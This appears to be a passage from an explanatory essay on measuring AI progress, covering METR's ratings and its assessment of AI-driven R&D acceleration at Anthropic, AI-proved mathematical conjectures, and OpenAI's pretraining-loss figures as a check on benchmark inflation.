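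Models have improved at judgement tasks too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This suggests that progress extends beyond tasks with automatic graders. The rate of progress can't be calculated from these ratings because nobody knows how many doublings separate them, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

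Some companies have started to measure horizons on their own employees' work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these figures with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index. For matching models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, so the extrapolations appear to overstate both how long the horizons are and how fast they grow.

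But Naam compares two different kinds of task. Employees' requests depend on background knowledge and may be unclear, while METR has always described its own tasks as cleaner than real work. Some requests may also be impossible, an objection Naam addresses in a reply to critics. This could matter a great deal at 80% success, because if a fifth of long requests were impossible, no model could do better than 80% on them. The index also doesn't measure hours, so the extrapolation may be wrong. Naam's figures are a good reason not to read 27 hours on METR's tasks as 27 hours of office work, but they can't show how much of the gap comes from targeting.

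### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment in detail. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them.

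METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. These results concern well-specified tasks.

METR offered two explanations for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The invented figures below show why we can't tell from scores alone which explanation is right. They give the index of the best model at the start and end of two periods of equal length.

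| Models included | Start | Middle | End | First gain | Second gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 100 | 110 | 129 | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| All developers' | 100 | 112 | 129 | 12 | 17 | 1.4 |

The whole difference comes from the two-point gap in the middle column between Anthropic's 110 and a rival's 112. If the 112 reflects real capability, using Anthropic's 110 makes the later speed-up look too large. If the rival reached 112 through practice on benchmark tasks, the inflated score hides part of a real acceleration. Benchmark targeting can therefore make a recent speed-up look smaller or larger, depending on when the targeting happened and which developer did it.

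Anthropic could also have trained its models more on these kinds of tasks after October 2025, which would make the estimate of 1.9 too high. The internal evidence might rule this out, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the material that METR couldn't describe included key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress.

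Some conclusions were not redacted. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

The measured pace of progress matters for safety decisions as well as forecasts. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

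### Proofs of open problems

Some recent achievements can't be the result of leaked answers because the problems were previously unsolved. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures in analysis. OpenAI published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

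Lenient grading can't explain these results either. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step, whereas a patch that still has a bug may pass a few unit tests. Selection also matters less than it does on a leaderboard. OpenAI may have tried many problems and announced only the successes, but failures on other attempts don't make a correct proof wrong. The announcements don't give the models' success rate, however. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving each problem would solve two out of 400 on average.

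The proofs are therefore very strong evidence that models have gained real mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence of general capability. Mathematics has checkable answers, so developers can give models enormous amounts of practice at it. That practice evidently transferred from problems with known solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This is much further than the small models in the OMEGA experiment could extend what they had learned, but it was still transfer within mathematics. Outside mathematics, METR's researchers found no use that same year for the evaluations that models had designed.

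The proofs also don't give a rate of progress. Two famous results five months apart are too few to establish a trend, and nobody has a good measure of how much harder one open problem is than another.

### Pretraining loss

Another way to avoid inflated scores is to measure a model before post-training begins. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the post includes the company's internal measurements. The measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is

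loss = −(1 / N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use the formula above, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the third model.

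*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. On these lines, loss fell further in the nine months after February than in the previous three years. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so more compute alone would not be expected to produce such a sharp change. Raschka (2026) welcomed the data in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining is still improving.

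Post-training can't inflate these figures, because OpenAI measures the base model before it practices in training environments. A better harness or a lucky choice among post-trained variants doesn't affect them either. According to OpenAI, reasoning step by step also doesn't reduce the loss. The acceleration in pretraining is therefore good evidence that benchmark targeting in post-training is not the only reason scores have risen quickly in 2026.

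However, the test text is all code. A developer that added more code to its pretraining data, or code more like its own, could lower this loss without improving the model's predictions of other text. AI now writes much of the code at leading companies, and models trained on AI-written code might predict such code especially well. The fit also includes only a few models from after February. Losses on several kinds of private text, such as legal documents and laboratory notes, would be better evidence of a general improvement.

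Loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean capability is growing seven times as fast. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but doesn't change in step with it. A small reduction in loss might make no practical difference at one level and enable new kinds of work at another. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to that range in five to six months, but the prediction that new abilities will appear there is much less certain than that calculation.

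Loss could also help researchers find out whether inflation is growing. They could use older models to work out what benchmark score usually goes with each level of loss, then calculate for newer models

excess = actual score − score predicted from loss

The excess would reflect everything post-training adds, including useful skills, so it would not measure inflation directly. But if it stayed at about 15 points from one generation of models to the next, growing inflation from post-training would be unlikely to explain the rise in scores. If it grew from 15 points to 30, researchers would have to find out how much of the increase carried over to other work.

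Comparing companies' models by loss would require several companies to publish losses on the same text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) supports loss as one possible shared measure and thanks OpenAI for publishing its figures despite the disadvantage to itself. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.
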